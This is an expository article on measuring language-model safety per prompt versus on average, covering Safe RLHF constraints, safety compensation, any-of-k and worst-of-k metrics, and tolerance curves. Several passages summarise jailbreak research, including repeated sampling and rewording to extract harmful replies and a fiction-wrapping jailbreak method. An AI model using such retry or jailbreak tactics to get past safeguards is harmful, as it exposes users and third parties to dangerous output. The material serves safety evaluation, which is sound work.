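# Measuring per-prompt versus aggregate safety of aligned language models

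## Safety on average and safety on every prompt

A language model answers a prompt with a completion, which it builds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually samples the next token from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on another. The aggregate harmful rate is the share of all completions, across all prompts, that are unsafe. Per-prompt measures record how often, or how badly, the model fails on each prompt. A low aggregate rate can come from a model that fails nearly every time on a few prompts or from one that fails occasionally on almost all of them.

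The same distinction applies to training. Developers can train a model to be as helpful as possible within a safety limit that holds either on average across completions or for each prompt separately.

### A limit on expected cost

Most training of this kind builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two completions to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score completions, and training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring completions. A single score works poorly when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal does less harm. The researchers therefore asked annotators to rank completions separately for helpfulness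 and harm, and trained a second scoring model, the cost model, on the harm data.

The cost model needs a zero point that separates safe completions from unsafe ones. Rankings alone can't set it, because adding ten to every score would leave every comparison unchanged. So annotators also labelled each completion safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The training loss pushes the cost of unsafe completions above zero and that of safe ones below it. Under this loss, the sigmoid of the cost, 1/(1 + e^(−cost)), can be read as an estimate of the probability that a completion is unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +5 to about 99.3%, and −10 to about 0.005%.

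With both scoring models in hand, Safe RLHF poses a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,y)\right]+d\le 0$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $D$ the distribution of training prompts, and $y$ a completion. The language model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives completion $y$ to prompt $x$. $R$ is the reward model's score, $C$ is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $D$ and completions from the model. The developer chooses the safety margin $d$, and the constraint requires the expected cost to be at most $-d$. In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) list limits of 0, −3 and −3 for three successive rounds of training. Later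 papers keep the constraint but change the notation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) puts $d$ alone on the right-hand side, so a larger $d$ loosens the limit instead of tightening it as in the original. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses $\tau$ on the right-hand side and adds to the objective a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

To apply the constraint during training, Dai and colleagues weight the cost by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Training raises $\lambda$ while the running average of the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below the limit. All prompts share the same $\lambda$ and the same running average.

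### Safety compensation

The average was a second choice. Dai and colleagues first stated their goal in a stricter form:

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for all } x\sim D \text{ and } y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

Every completion to every prompt has to be safe. They replaced this with the expectation because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of all possible responses, and they called the result a surrogate. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, go back to the strict form. They call a model "expected safe" if its expected cost is at or below zero and "critically safe" if it meets the strict constraint. Every critically safe model is expected safe, since an average of numbers at or below zero is itself at or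 below zero. The converse fails, as Peng and colleagues show with a dataset of two prompts. The model's completion to the first prompt has a cost of −10, and its completion to the second has a cost of +5. The average is

$$\frac{-10+5}{2}=-2.5$$

so the model is expected safe with room to spare, and one of its two answers is unsafe. Their name for this is safety compensation: the very safe completion pays for the unsafe one.

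The example looks worse when the costs are converted into chances of harm. Under the sigmoid, the two completions have chances of 0.005% and 99.3%, which average to just under 50%, while a single completion with a cost of −2.5 would have a chance of about 8%. The gap arises because the predicted chance of harm is already close to zero well before the cost falls to −10. Further decreases carry almost no information about harm, yet they count in full towards the average cost. An emphatic refusal to one user does not offset the harm of giving another user working instructions, whereas a profit in one shop does offset a loss in another.

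Training under the average constraint can leave a model safe on average but unsafe on some prompts. The multiplier $\lambda$ weights every point of cost equally, so lowering the cost of a refusal from −10 to −12 counts as much as lowering that of a harmful answer from +1 to −1. Once the running average is under the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks for every prompt, including those on which the model still fails. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Peng and colleagues also write that some responses may become overly restrictive while others stay unsafe.

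Safe completions can offset unsafe ones in the average on real prompts too. Peng and colleagues assembled a training set on which Alpaca-7B, a small open model, already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its completions were unsafe. Further training on the average constraint did not make the model safer. The researchers selected the prompts to produce this starting point, so the result shows that an acceptable average can hide many unsafe completions but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

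A lower limit helps less than one might expect. Suppose that no completion can cost less than $-M$, and let $H$ be the aggregate harmful rate. Safe completions can pull the average down to $-M(1-H)$ at the very most, and unsafe ones only push it up. An expected cost of $-d$ or lower therefore implies

$$H\le 1-\frac{d}{M}$$

and nothing stronger. With $d=3$ and $M=20$, roughly the range of costs that Dai and colleagues plot for their first cost model, the guarantee is that at most 85% of completions are unsafe. With $d=0$ it is empty. Actual training does far better than this worst case: human annotators found that the harmful share on the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds. That improvement is an empirical finding, and the constraint alone does not entail it.

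A similar contrast appears in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares constraints on the average training example with constraints on each example. With Llama2-7b, optimising under average constraints raised the probability of refusals to unsafe prompts but left more spread across samples. In another comparison of preferred and rejected answers, constraints on each example gave more concentrated distributions. These results concern the probability of fixed texts and do not directly show how often sampled completions do harm.

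### A tolerance in place of zero

Taken literally, the strict constraint covers every completion the model could produce, however improbable, and that means nearly all text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The last step of that computation normally gives every token a positive probability, so a completion's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, is also positive. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful answer has a probability of 1%, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-200}$, so it violates the constraint even though no one will ever see it. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats this as a kind of smoothing, in which the model gives a little probability to words that do not belong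 in the context.

An exception is truncation sampling, which makes some completions impossible by setting the probability of some tokens, usually the unlikely ones, to zero before each draw. But a harmful answer can consist of quite probable tokens, which truncation does not remove. Whoever runs the model can also change the truncation setting. Safe RLHF used a "top p" of 1 in training, which truncates nothing.

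Even without the stray probabilities, nobody could verify the strict constraint. Peng and colleagues note that searching for a critically safe model means covering a combinatorial space of responses under a cost function with no explicit form. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, settle for the average constraint for much the same reason, because the strict one requires the cost of every possible response to be zero or less. The cost model also makes mistakes. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds put 85.83% of test completions on the correct side of zero, so a language model whose responses all scored zero or less could still produce text that people would call unsafe.

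A usable version replaces "never" with "rarely". Define the per-prompt harm probability as

$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,y)>0\right]$$

the chance that one completion sampled for prompt $x$ is unsafe. A person or a different classifier can stand in for the cost model as the judge. The strict constraint demands $p(x)=0$ on every prompt, and the tolerant one demands $p(x)\le\delta$ for some small $\delta$. Operations researchers call a requirement of this type a chance constraint. Charnes and Cooper published on chance-constrained programming in 1959, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) takes the idea to the fine-tuning of language models.

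The choice of $\delta$ depends on how severe the harm is and how often users send the prompt. At $\delta=0.001$, a prompt sent 10,000 times may yield ten unsafe completions on average. A developer might accept that many crude jokes but not that many poison recipes. Because no one can test every prompt, an evaluator usually also needs a tolerance for the share of prompts on which $p(x)$ may exceed $\delta$.

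### The table of prompts and completions

When a model is in use, both the prompt and the completion sampled for it vary. Du and colleagues write their helpfulness objective as an average over completions for each prompt, nested inside an average over prompts. Harm can be measured the same way. The inner average is the harmful rate on prompt $x$, $p(x)$, and the outer average is the aggregate harmful rate, $H=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)]$.

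An evaluation that samples $k$ completions for each of $n$ prompts produces a table with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, with a verdict or cost in each cell. Each row corresponds to a specific prompt, but the columns have no such meaning. The third completion to one prompt has no connection with the third completion to another, so the cells within any row can be shuffled without losing information. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer five prompts five times.

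| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe completions, prompt 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unsafe completions, prompt 2 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unsafe completions, prompt 3 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unsafe completions, prompt 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unsafe completions, prompt 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Whole table | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Prompts with any unsafe completion | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Highest rate on one prompt | 100% | 20% |

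The 20% is the chance of harm when a model replies once to a randomly chosen prompt from this set, and A and B tie on that measure. They differ when someone can press "regenerate". Repeated attempts will eventually get a harmful reply from B on every prompt. With A, judging from five samples, retrying gains nothing on four of the prompts and is unnecessary on the remaining one, where the first attempt succeeds. The repairs differ as well, because a developer could deal with A by finding and fixing one bad prompt, while B has no such target. Which model is safer depends on which of these situations the evaluator cares about, and the last two rows of the table rank the models differently.

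A standard identity for the variance of a yes-or-no outcome makes the split exact:

$$H(1-H)=\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)\,(1-p(x))\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left[p(x)\right]$$

The first term on the right is variation among completions to the same prompt, and the second is variation among prompts. If the row rates above are the true values of $p(x)$, both models have a total of 0.16, all of it between prompts for A and within prompts for B. The left side depends only on the aggregate rate $H$, so measuring $H$ more precisely cannot reveal how the total is split.

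With the same $k$ in every row, the mean of the row means equals the mean of the whole table. Getting a different answer requires a row summary other than the mean, such as whether any completion was unsafe or how high the worst cost was. Averaging can also hide a high cost within a row. Nine completions at −4 and one at +20 average −1.6, so a limit on each prompt's expected cost would prevent low costs on some prompts from offsetting high costs on others, but would still allow this offsetting between completions to the same prompt.

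The two-prompt example is a table with two rows, one for each prompt, and a single column of completions. One completion is unsafe, but we can't tell from the table whether the model always answers the second prompt harmfully or just happened to do so this time. Peng and colleagues also evaluate their trained models on one response per test prompt, as do Dai and colleagues in their plots of reward against cost. Dai and colleagues generated the responses for those plots by greedy search, which always takes the most probable token and so removes the variation among completions.

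That variation is substantial in their annotation data, where each prompt received three to six different responses. In the first round, Dai and colleagues collected 31,335 pairs of completions to the same prompt. Both completions were safe in 12,811 pairs, both were unsafe in 13,687, and one was safe and the other unsafe in 4,837. About 26% of the pairs with at least one unsafe completion therefore also contained a safe one. By the third round, that figure had risen to 65% (3,688 of 5,661), and unsafe completions had become rarer. Training may not account for the whole shift, because the researchers also changed the mix of prompts between rounds and added new attack prompts from the second round on.

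## Metrics from safe-or-unsafe verdicts

When a judge decides only whether each completion is safe or unsafe, the per-prompt harm probability $p(x)$ summarizes how a model behaves on prompt $x$. The metrics differ in how they combine these probabilities across prompts. An evaluator can only estimate $p(x)$ from samples, but the definitions are easier to compare if we treat $p(x)$ as known.

Models A and B had the same aggregate rate in the five-prompt table. Suppose they now answer 100 equally weighted prompts and their aggregate rates differ. Model A always fails on two of the prompts and never on the other 98, while Model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt.

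### Four ways to combine the probabilities

The aggregate harmful rate, $H=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)]$, is the probability that a single reply to a random prompt from $D$ is unsafe. A's rate is 2% and B's is 1%, so over a million prompts drawn from $D$, with one reply each, A would produce about 20,000 unsafe completions and B about 10,000.

The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe completion among $k$ samples. If the samples are independent, all $k$ are safe with probability $(1-p(x))^k$, and the expected rate is

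$$U_k=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right]$$

This is the chance that someone who picks a prompt at random and sends it $k$ times gets at least one unsafe completion. A's rate is 2% at every $k$, because retrying makes no difference on a prompt where the model always or never fails. B's rate rises as $k$ increases.

The share of prompts above a tolerance $\delta$ is

$$S(\delta)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[p(x)>\delta\right]$$

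This metric counts the prompts that break the tolerant constraint $p(x)\le\delta$, and the result depends heavily on the tolerance $\delta$. At a tolerance of 0.1%, B breaks the constraint on every prompt and A on 2% of them. At 5%, A still breaks it on 2% of prompts, but B doesn't break it on any.

The highest harm probability, $p_{\max}=\max_x p(x)$, is the failure rate on the model's worst prompt. The tolerant constraint holds for every prompt in the set exactly when $p_{\max}\le\delta$.

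| Metric | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate harmful rate | 2% | 1% | B |
| Any-of-2 rate | 2% | 1.99% | B, barely |
| Any-of-3 rate | 2% | 2.97% | A |
| Any-of-10 rate | 2% | 9.6% | A |
| Any-of-100 rate | 2% | 63.4% | A |
| Share of prompts above 0.1% | 2% | 100% | A |
| Share of prompts above 5% | 2% | 0% | B |
| Highest $p(x)$ | 100% | 1% | B |

All the rows below the first are per-prompt measures, and A is safer by some and B by others. B's any-of-10 rate is nearly five times A's, while A's highest $p(x)$ is a hundred times B's. A claim that a training method improves "per-prompt safety" therefore means little without a named metric.

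The highest $p(x)$ also depends on how many prompts the evaluator tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of $n$ independently drawn prompts has $p(x)>\delta$ as $1-(1-S(\delta))^n$. If 2% of all prompts are as bad as A's worst two, a test of ten random prompts will include none of them about 82% of the time, and the evaluator will report a highest $p(x)$ of zero. The wording of a prompt also affects $p(x)$. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Angell and colleagues estimated a harm probability of 0.02% on one question about spreading xenophobia and 45% on the most harmful of 25 paraphrases.

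### Retrying one prompt and trying many

Toxicity researchers were using the any-of-k rate by 2020. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took about 100,000 half-sentences from the web, sampled 25 continuations of each from five language models, and measured how often an automated detector rated at least one continuation as toxic. The rate was 44% to 60% even for half-sentences that were not toxic themselves. *Aya Model* (2024), which evaluates a multilingual model, uses the same metric and notes that it rises with the number of samples.

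In coding and maths, the same formula is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Replacing "correct" with "unsafe" turns pass@k into the any-of-k rate. The similarly named pass^k is the share of tasks on which all $k$ attempts succeed, so it equals $1-U_k$ if success means a safe completion.

The term "attack success rate" is more troublesome because studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) use it both for single attempts and for the best of many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing the two to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix the problem, because the two numbers measure different things.

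The number of attempts allowed can change which jailbreak method appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a rewriting method with one that wraps the request in layers of fiction. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and the fiction method got one, but trailed by 50 when each was limited to five. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

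The formula for $U_k$ assumes that completions are independent given the prompt. Separate requests to an unchanged model, each with fresh random draws, should be nearly independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same assumption but treats it as an approximation, because server conditions can correlate one response with the next. In the extreme case, a service stores its first completion and returns it on every retry, so the any-of-k rate never rises above $H$. The formula also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal, since $p$ then changes between attempts.

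Sending many different prompts carries another kind of risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define "aggregate risk" as the chance of at least one unsafe completion when each of $n$ prompts gets a single reply. Despite the name, it is not the aggregate harmful rate, but it does depend on it. If the prompts are independent draws from $D$, the expected aggregate risk is

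$$1-(1-H)^n$$

and the way harm varies between prompts drops out. With ten random prompts, the risk is 18.3% for A and 9.6% for B. With ten tries at one random prompt, it is 2% for A and 9.6% for B. A user who asks about many different things is therefore safer with B, and one who keeps repeating a single request is safer with A.

### Why evenly spread harm raises the any-of-k rate

If each model answers all 100 prompts ten times, model A produces 20 unsafe completions, all on the same two prompts. Model B produces about ten, spread over an average of 9.6 prompts. The any-of-10 rate counts a prompt once, however many of its completions are unsafe, so 18 of A's 20 unsafe completions don't affect its rate.

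The mathematical reason is that $f(p)=1-(1-p)^k$ is concave, meaning that its slope falls as $p$ rises. Its second derivative is

$$f''(p)=-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}\le 0$$

Two bounds follow. A concave curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points, and the line from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=1$ is just $p$, so $f(p)\ge p$. Jensen's inequality adds that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Together they give

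$$H\ \le\ U_k\ \le\ 1-(1-H)^k$$

The any-of-k rate equals the lower bound when every $p(x)$ is 0 or 1, as with A. It equals the upper bound when $p(x)$ is the same on every prompt, as with B. With an aggregate rate of 2%, the any-of-10 rate can range from 2% to 18.3%.

An analyst who pools all the verdicts and puts the overall rate into the formula gets the upper bound by mistake. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the metric has to be calculated for each task separately and then averaged, because pooling first generally gives a different quantity. For A, pooling would give an any-of-10 rate of 18.3% instead of 2%.

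Converting in the other direction is no more reliable. Gehman and colleagues found that at least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations was toxic for 50% of the non-toxic half-sentences. Under the two bounds, between 2.7% and 50% of all continuations could have been toxic.

The bounds also limit when a ranking can reverse. Because $1-(1-H)^k$ is never more than $kH$, a model with the lower aggregate rate can have the higher any-of-k rate only if $k$ exceeds the ratio of the two aggregate rates. For A and B the ratio is 2, and the ranking reverses at $k=3$. If A's aggregate rate were 10% and B's still 1%, the ranking could not reverse before $k=11$. If the harmful shares measured before and after Safe RLHF training (53.08% and 2.45%) were the true aggregate rates, the exact bounds would rule out a reversal at any $k$ up to 30. For models from two constrained training methods with aggregate rates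 of, say, 3% and 2%, the ranking could reverse at $k=2$.

Concentrating harm on fewer prompts raises the highest $p(x)$, $p_{\max}$. For a given average $H$, $p_{\max}$ is lowest when every prompt carries the same risk, in which case it equals $H$. It reaches 100% if the model always fails on even one prompt. A training method that moves harm from many prompts onto a few can therefore lower the any-of-k rate while raising $p_{\max}$.

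The any-of-k rate can also conflict with the share of prompts on which all $k$ completions are unsafe. The expected all-unsafe share is $\mathbb{E}[p(x)^k]$, and since $p^k$ is convex, concentrated harm raises it. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 110 ordinary office tasks that left openings for unsafe actions, with five attempts at each. The share of tasks with at least one unsafe attempt was 27.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 76.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 90.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Gemini was unsafe on all five attempts at 53.6% of the tasks, against 48.2% for DeepSeek, which reverses their order. That difference is only six tasks and could be due to chance.

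The gap in mixed outcomes is wider. DeepSeek had both safe and unsafe attempts on 47 tasks, and Gemini had both on 25. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the average $p$ is fixed, mixed outcomes become rarer as $p$ varies more. In that paper the variation comes from hints added to a prompt, but the inequality also applies to variation between prompts.

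Changing the sampling settings can redistribute harm across prompts while the average stays almost the same. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is. The average success rate of single attempts was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the per-prompt probabilities became far more varied. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same completion every time, so each $p(x)$ is 0 or 1 and retrying doesn't change the outcome. As the temperature rises, prompts take on probabilities between 0 and 1, and the any-of-k rate can increase even if the aggregate rate doesn't change.

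### The tolerance curve

A single tolerance is an arbitrary cut-off, and the ranking of A and B depends on where it falls. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, avoid the choice by plotting the whole curve, in their case the share of maths problems that a model solves with at least a given reliability. Their results hold for harm too, with lower values now the better ones. The area under $S(\delta)$ equals the aggregate rate $H$, and the any-of-k rate is a weighted average of the same curve:

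$$U_k=\int_0^1 k(1-\delta)^{k-1}\,S(\delta)\,d\delta$$

The highest $p(x)$ is also on the graph, at the point where the curve drops to zero.

The weights $k(1-\delta)^{k-1}$ add up to 1, and the average tolerance under them is $1/(k+1)$. At $k=1$ every tolerance counts equally. At $k=99$ the average is 1%, so the result depends mainly on how many prompts have at least a small chance of harm. A's curve is 2% for every tolerance below 100%, so any weighting gives 2%. B's curve is 100% for tolerances below 1% and zero for all others. Its any-of-k rate is therefore the total weight on tolerances below 1%, which is 9.6% at $k=10$ and 63.4% at $k=100$.

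Dragoi and colleagues also prove that if one model's curve is never above another's, its any-of-k rate is no higher at any $k$. The same holds for the aggregate rate and the highest $p(x)$, so every metric in the table puts the two models in the same order or ties them. The metrics can disagree only if the curves cross, as those of A and B do at 1%.

Conversely, a lower any-of-k rate at every $k$ does not guarantee a lower share of prompts above every tolerance. Suppose one model fails half the time on every prompt, and another always fails on half the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an aggregate rate of 50%, and the first model has the higher any-of-k rate at every $k$ above 1. Yet none of its prompts has a failure rate above a tolerance of 60%, while half of the second model's prompts do.

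Curves cross in real comparisons of training methods. Dragoi and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and KL-Cov, on a set of integration problems. Their single-attempt success rates were nearly equal, at 59.7% and 58.6%. GRPO solved 66.0% of the problems in at least 20% of attempts, against 62.0% for KL-Cov, but KL-Cov solved 56.3% in at least 80% of attempts, against 48.7% for GRPO. These figures measure correct answers rather than harmful ones, so they show only that training methods with almost the same average success rate can distribute their successes differently across problems.

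### Large k, and the case for the whole curve

As $k$ grows, the any-of-k rate approaches $S(0)$, the share of prompts with nonzero $p(x)$. This share is 2% for A and 100% for B. Without truncation, the limit for any ordinary model is 100% on almost any set of prompts, because even very improbable harmful completions make $p(x)$ nonzero.

Models can become indistinguishable long before the limit. B and a model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt have any-of-100 rates of 63.4% and 86.7%, respectively. Their any-of-1,000 rates both round to 100%, although the second model produces twice as many unsafe completions as B.

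Angell and colleagues raised $k$ to 10,000 on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. They tested small open models and used an automated judge to score the completions. For comparison, they also scored one greedy completion per request.

| Model | Harmful greedy completion | At least one harmful completion in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
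| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At 10,000 samples, Llama-3.2-1B is within half a point of the maximum score, so even a much worse model could barely score higher. The other four models' scores are still far apart, and differ more clearly than they do on greedy completions. The ranking also changes with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer requests with a harmful completion than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples, and more after that.

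How fast a model approaches the limit depends on the prompts where it rarely fails. The chance that $k$ completions are all safe shrinks exponentially on a single prompt, as $(1-p(x))^k$, but the average of this chance over prompts can shrink much more slowly. If $p(x)$ were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the share of prompts without an unsafe completion would be $1/(k+1)$, or 9.1% after ten samples. If $p(x)$ were 50% on every prompt, which gives the same average, that share would be about 0.1%.

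In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the slow pattern in jailbreak attempts against several leading models of the time on 159 harmful prompts. They traced it to a minority of prompts on which each attempt was very unlikely to succeed. Llama 3 8B did not show the pattern, because attackers succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed. Extrapolating from a small $k$ to a large one is therefore risky without an estimate of how many prompts have a $p(x)$ near zero.

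Dragoi and colleagues object to a large $k$ in maths because a model can guess the right answer. On one task with only 30 possible answers, their untrained base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. This objection has less force for harm, since working instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if the model produced them by luck. Judge errors are a closer parallel to lucky guesses, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe completion in 10,000 would give a perfectly safe model an any-of-10,000 rate of 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 harmful requests. The any-of-100 rate was 100% when they searched for refusal phrases but 50% when they used a language model as the judge.

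No single $k$ avoids all these problems, so evaluators should report $U_k$ as a curve, from $k=1$ up to the number of samples they drew per prompt. The same verdicts supply every point on it, so this needs no further sampling. A flat curve indicates that the same prompts fail again and again, and a steep one that harm is thinly spread. Even the step from one sample to two is informative, because

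$$\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]=2H-U_2-H^2$$

An evaluator needs only two completions per prompt to estimate how much of the variation in verdicts is between prompts and how much is between completions of the same prompt.

Studies of ordinary task success show that comparing models at a single number of attempts can miss how they compare at others. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a version given further reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks in five settings. The further training raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the setting. The difference was no longer statistically significant for at least one success in five attempts, and had almost vanished at 20. The researchers take this as a sign that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Safety training could likewise make harm rarer on each bad prompt without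 eliminating it on any, which would look like a large gain at $k=1$ and almost none at a large $k$. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares versions of the software that runs a model as an agent. The version with the best single-attempt score on 300 questions was not the one that solved the most questions at least once in 128 attempts.

However, the any-of-k curve is a poor measure of the worst prompt. Raising $p(x)$ from 50% to 100% on one prompt in 100 adds half a percentage point to the rate at $k=1$ but only about 0.001 points at $k=10$. Evaluators who care about such prompts also need to report the tolerance curve, or at least the highest $p(x)$ and the number of prompts it was taken over.

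## Metrics from graded harm scores

When a judge only labels responses safe or unsafe, a single number, $p(x)$, describes a model's behaviour on a prompt. A cost model also scores how harmful each response is, so describing that behaviour requires a distribution of costs. Two sensible ways of summarizing such a distribution can rank two models in opposite orders, even on a single prompt.

Suppose two training methods each produce a model whose costs are normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that don't vary by prompt. Method A's costs have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 8, while Method B's have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 3.

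| Metric | Method A | Method B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −12 | −8 | A |
| Mean rectified cost | 0.23 | 0.004 | B |
| Worst-of-2 cost | −7.5 | −6.3 | A |
| Worst-of-3 cost | −5.2 | −5.5 | B, barely |
| Worst-of-10 cost | +0.3 | −3.4 | B |
| 75% quantile | −6.6 | −6.0 | A |
| 95% quantile | +1.2 | −3.1 | B |
| 95% CVaR | +4.5 | −1.8 | B |
| Unsafe share | 6.7% | 0.4% | B |

Method A's mean cost is four points lower than Method B's, but its costs vary so much that about one in 15 of its completions is unsafe, compared with one in 260 for Method B. A developer who looked only at mean cost would choose Method A, even though it produces about 17 times as many unsafe completions.

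### Mean and rectified cost

Mean cost, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]$, is the quantity that an expected-cost constraint limits. It ignores how widely the costs vary and where zero falls among them, which is what makes safety compensation possible. Rectified cost removes the credit for extra safety by replacing negative costs with zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C,0)\right]=H\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[C\mid C>0\right]$$

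The right-hand side is the aggregate harmful rate times the average cost of an unsafe completion. In the two-prompt example from Peng and colleagues, setting negative costs to zero changes the costs from −10 and +5 to 0 and +5, which raises the average from −2.5 to 2.5.

A rectified cost is never negative, so the average rectified cost can be zero only if every completion has a cost of zero or less. Peng and colleagues use this to restate their strict constraint as a condition on a single average, which their training algorithm can penalize.

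The equivalence holds only at exactly zero. Above zero, a few severe completions can produce the same rectified mean as many mild ones. A rectified mean of 0.1 could come from 1% of completions at +10, with the rest safe, or from every completion at +0.1. Reporting $H$ alongside the rectified mean separates frequency from severity, because dividing the rectified mean by $H$ gives the average cost of an unsafe completion. That average is about 3.5 for Method A and 0.9 for Method B, so Method A's unsafe completions are worse on average as well as more common.

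The order of averaging and rectifying also matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also calls its penalty rectified, but it averages first, using $\max(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0)$. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is 0 because the average cost is −2.5. The paper acknowledges that its objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. An evaluator could also average within each prompt, rectify, and then average over prompts, but completions to the same prompt could still offset each other.

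### Worst-of-k cost

The worst-of-k cost is the graded counterpart of the any-of-k rate. It describes someone who sends a prompt $k$ times and keeps the most harmful reply:

$$W_k=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le i\le k}C(x,y_i)\right]\right]$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are independent completions to the same prompt. If the costs are normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This gives −12 + 1.54 × 8 ≈ +0.3 for Method A and −8 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ −3.4 for Method B.

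This metric ignores the other $k-1$ completions, so one completion at +5 among nine refusals counts the same as ten completions at +5. Averaging over prompts also reintroduces compensation, because a prompt whose worst completion has a cost of −10 offsets one whose worst completion has a cost of +5. Method A's worst-of-10 cost is barely above zero and Method B's is well below it, yet half of A's prompts and 3.8% of B's would yield an unsafe completion in ten tries. To avoid compensation, an evaluator can report these any-of-10 rates, which are the share of prompts in the same data whose worst cost is above zero, or set negative worst costs to zero before averaging.

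The result also depends on where the variation comes from. So far the costs have varied among completions to the same prompt. Suppose instead that a model's cost never changes on a given prompt and all the variation is between prompts, with the same overall mean and standard deviation. Ten samples of a prompt would then have identical costs, so the worst-of-10 cost would equal the mean cost, −12 for Method A and −8 for Method B. The ranking reverses although the pooled cost distributions have not changed. If both kinds of variation are present and normal, with the same within-prompt standard deviation $\sigma_w$ on every prompt, then

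$$W_{10}\approx\mu+1.54\,\sigma_w$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. An evaluator therefore can't work out a worst-of-k cost from a histogram of pooled costs.

Taking the highest score also tends to select the cost model's overestimates. If ten refusals should all have scored −8 but the cost model's errors had a standard deviation of 3, the expected worst-of-10 cost would be −3.4, the same as Method B's.

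### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

The $q$-quantile is the lowest value that at least a share $q$ of the costs do not exceed:

$$Q(q)=\inf\{v:\Pr[C\le v]\ge q\}$$

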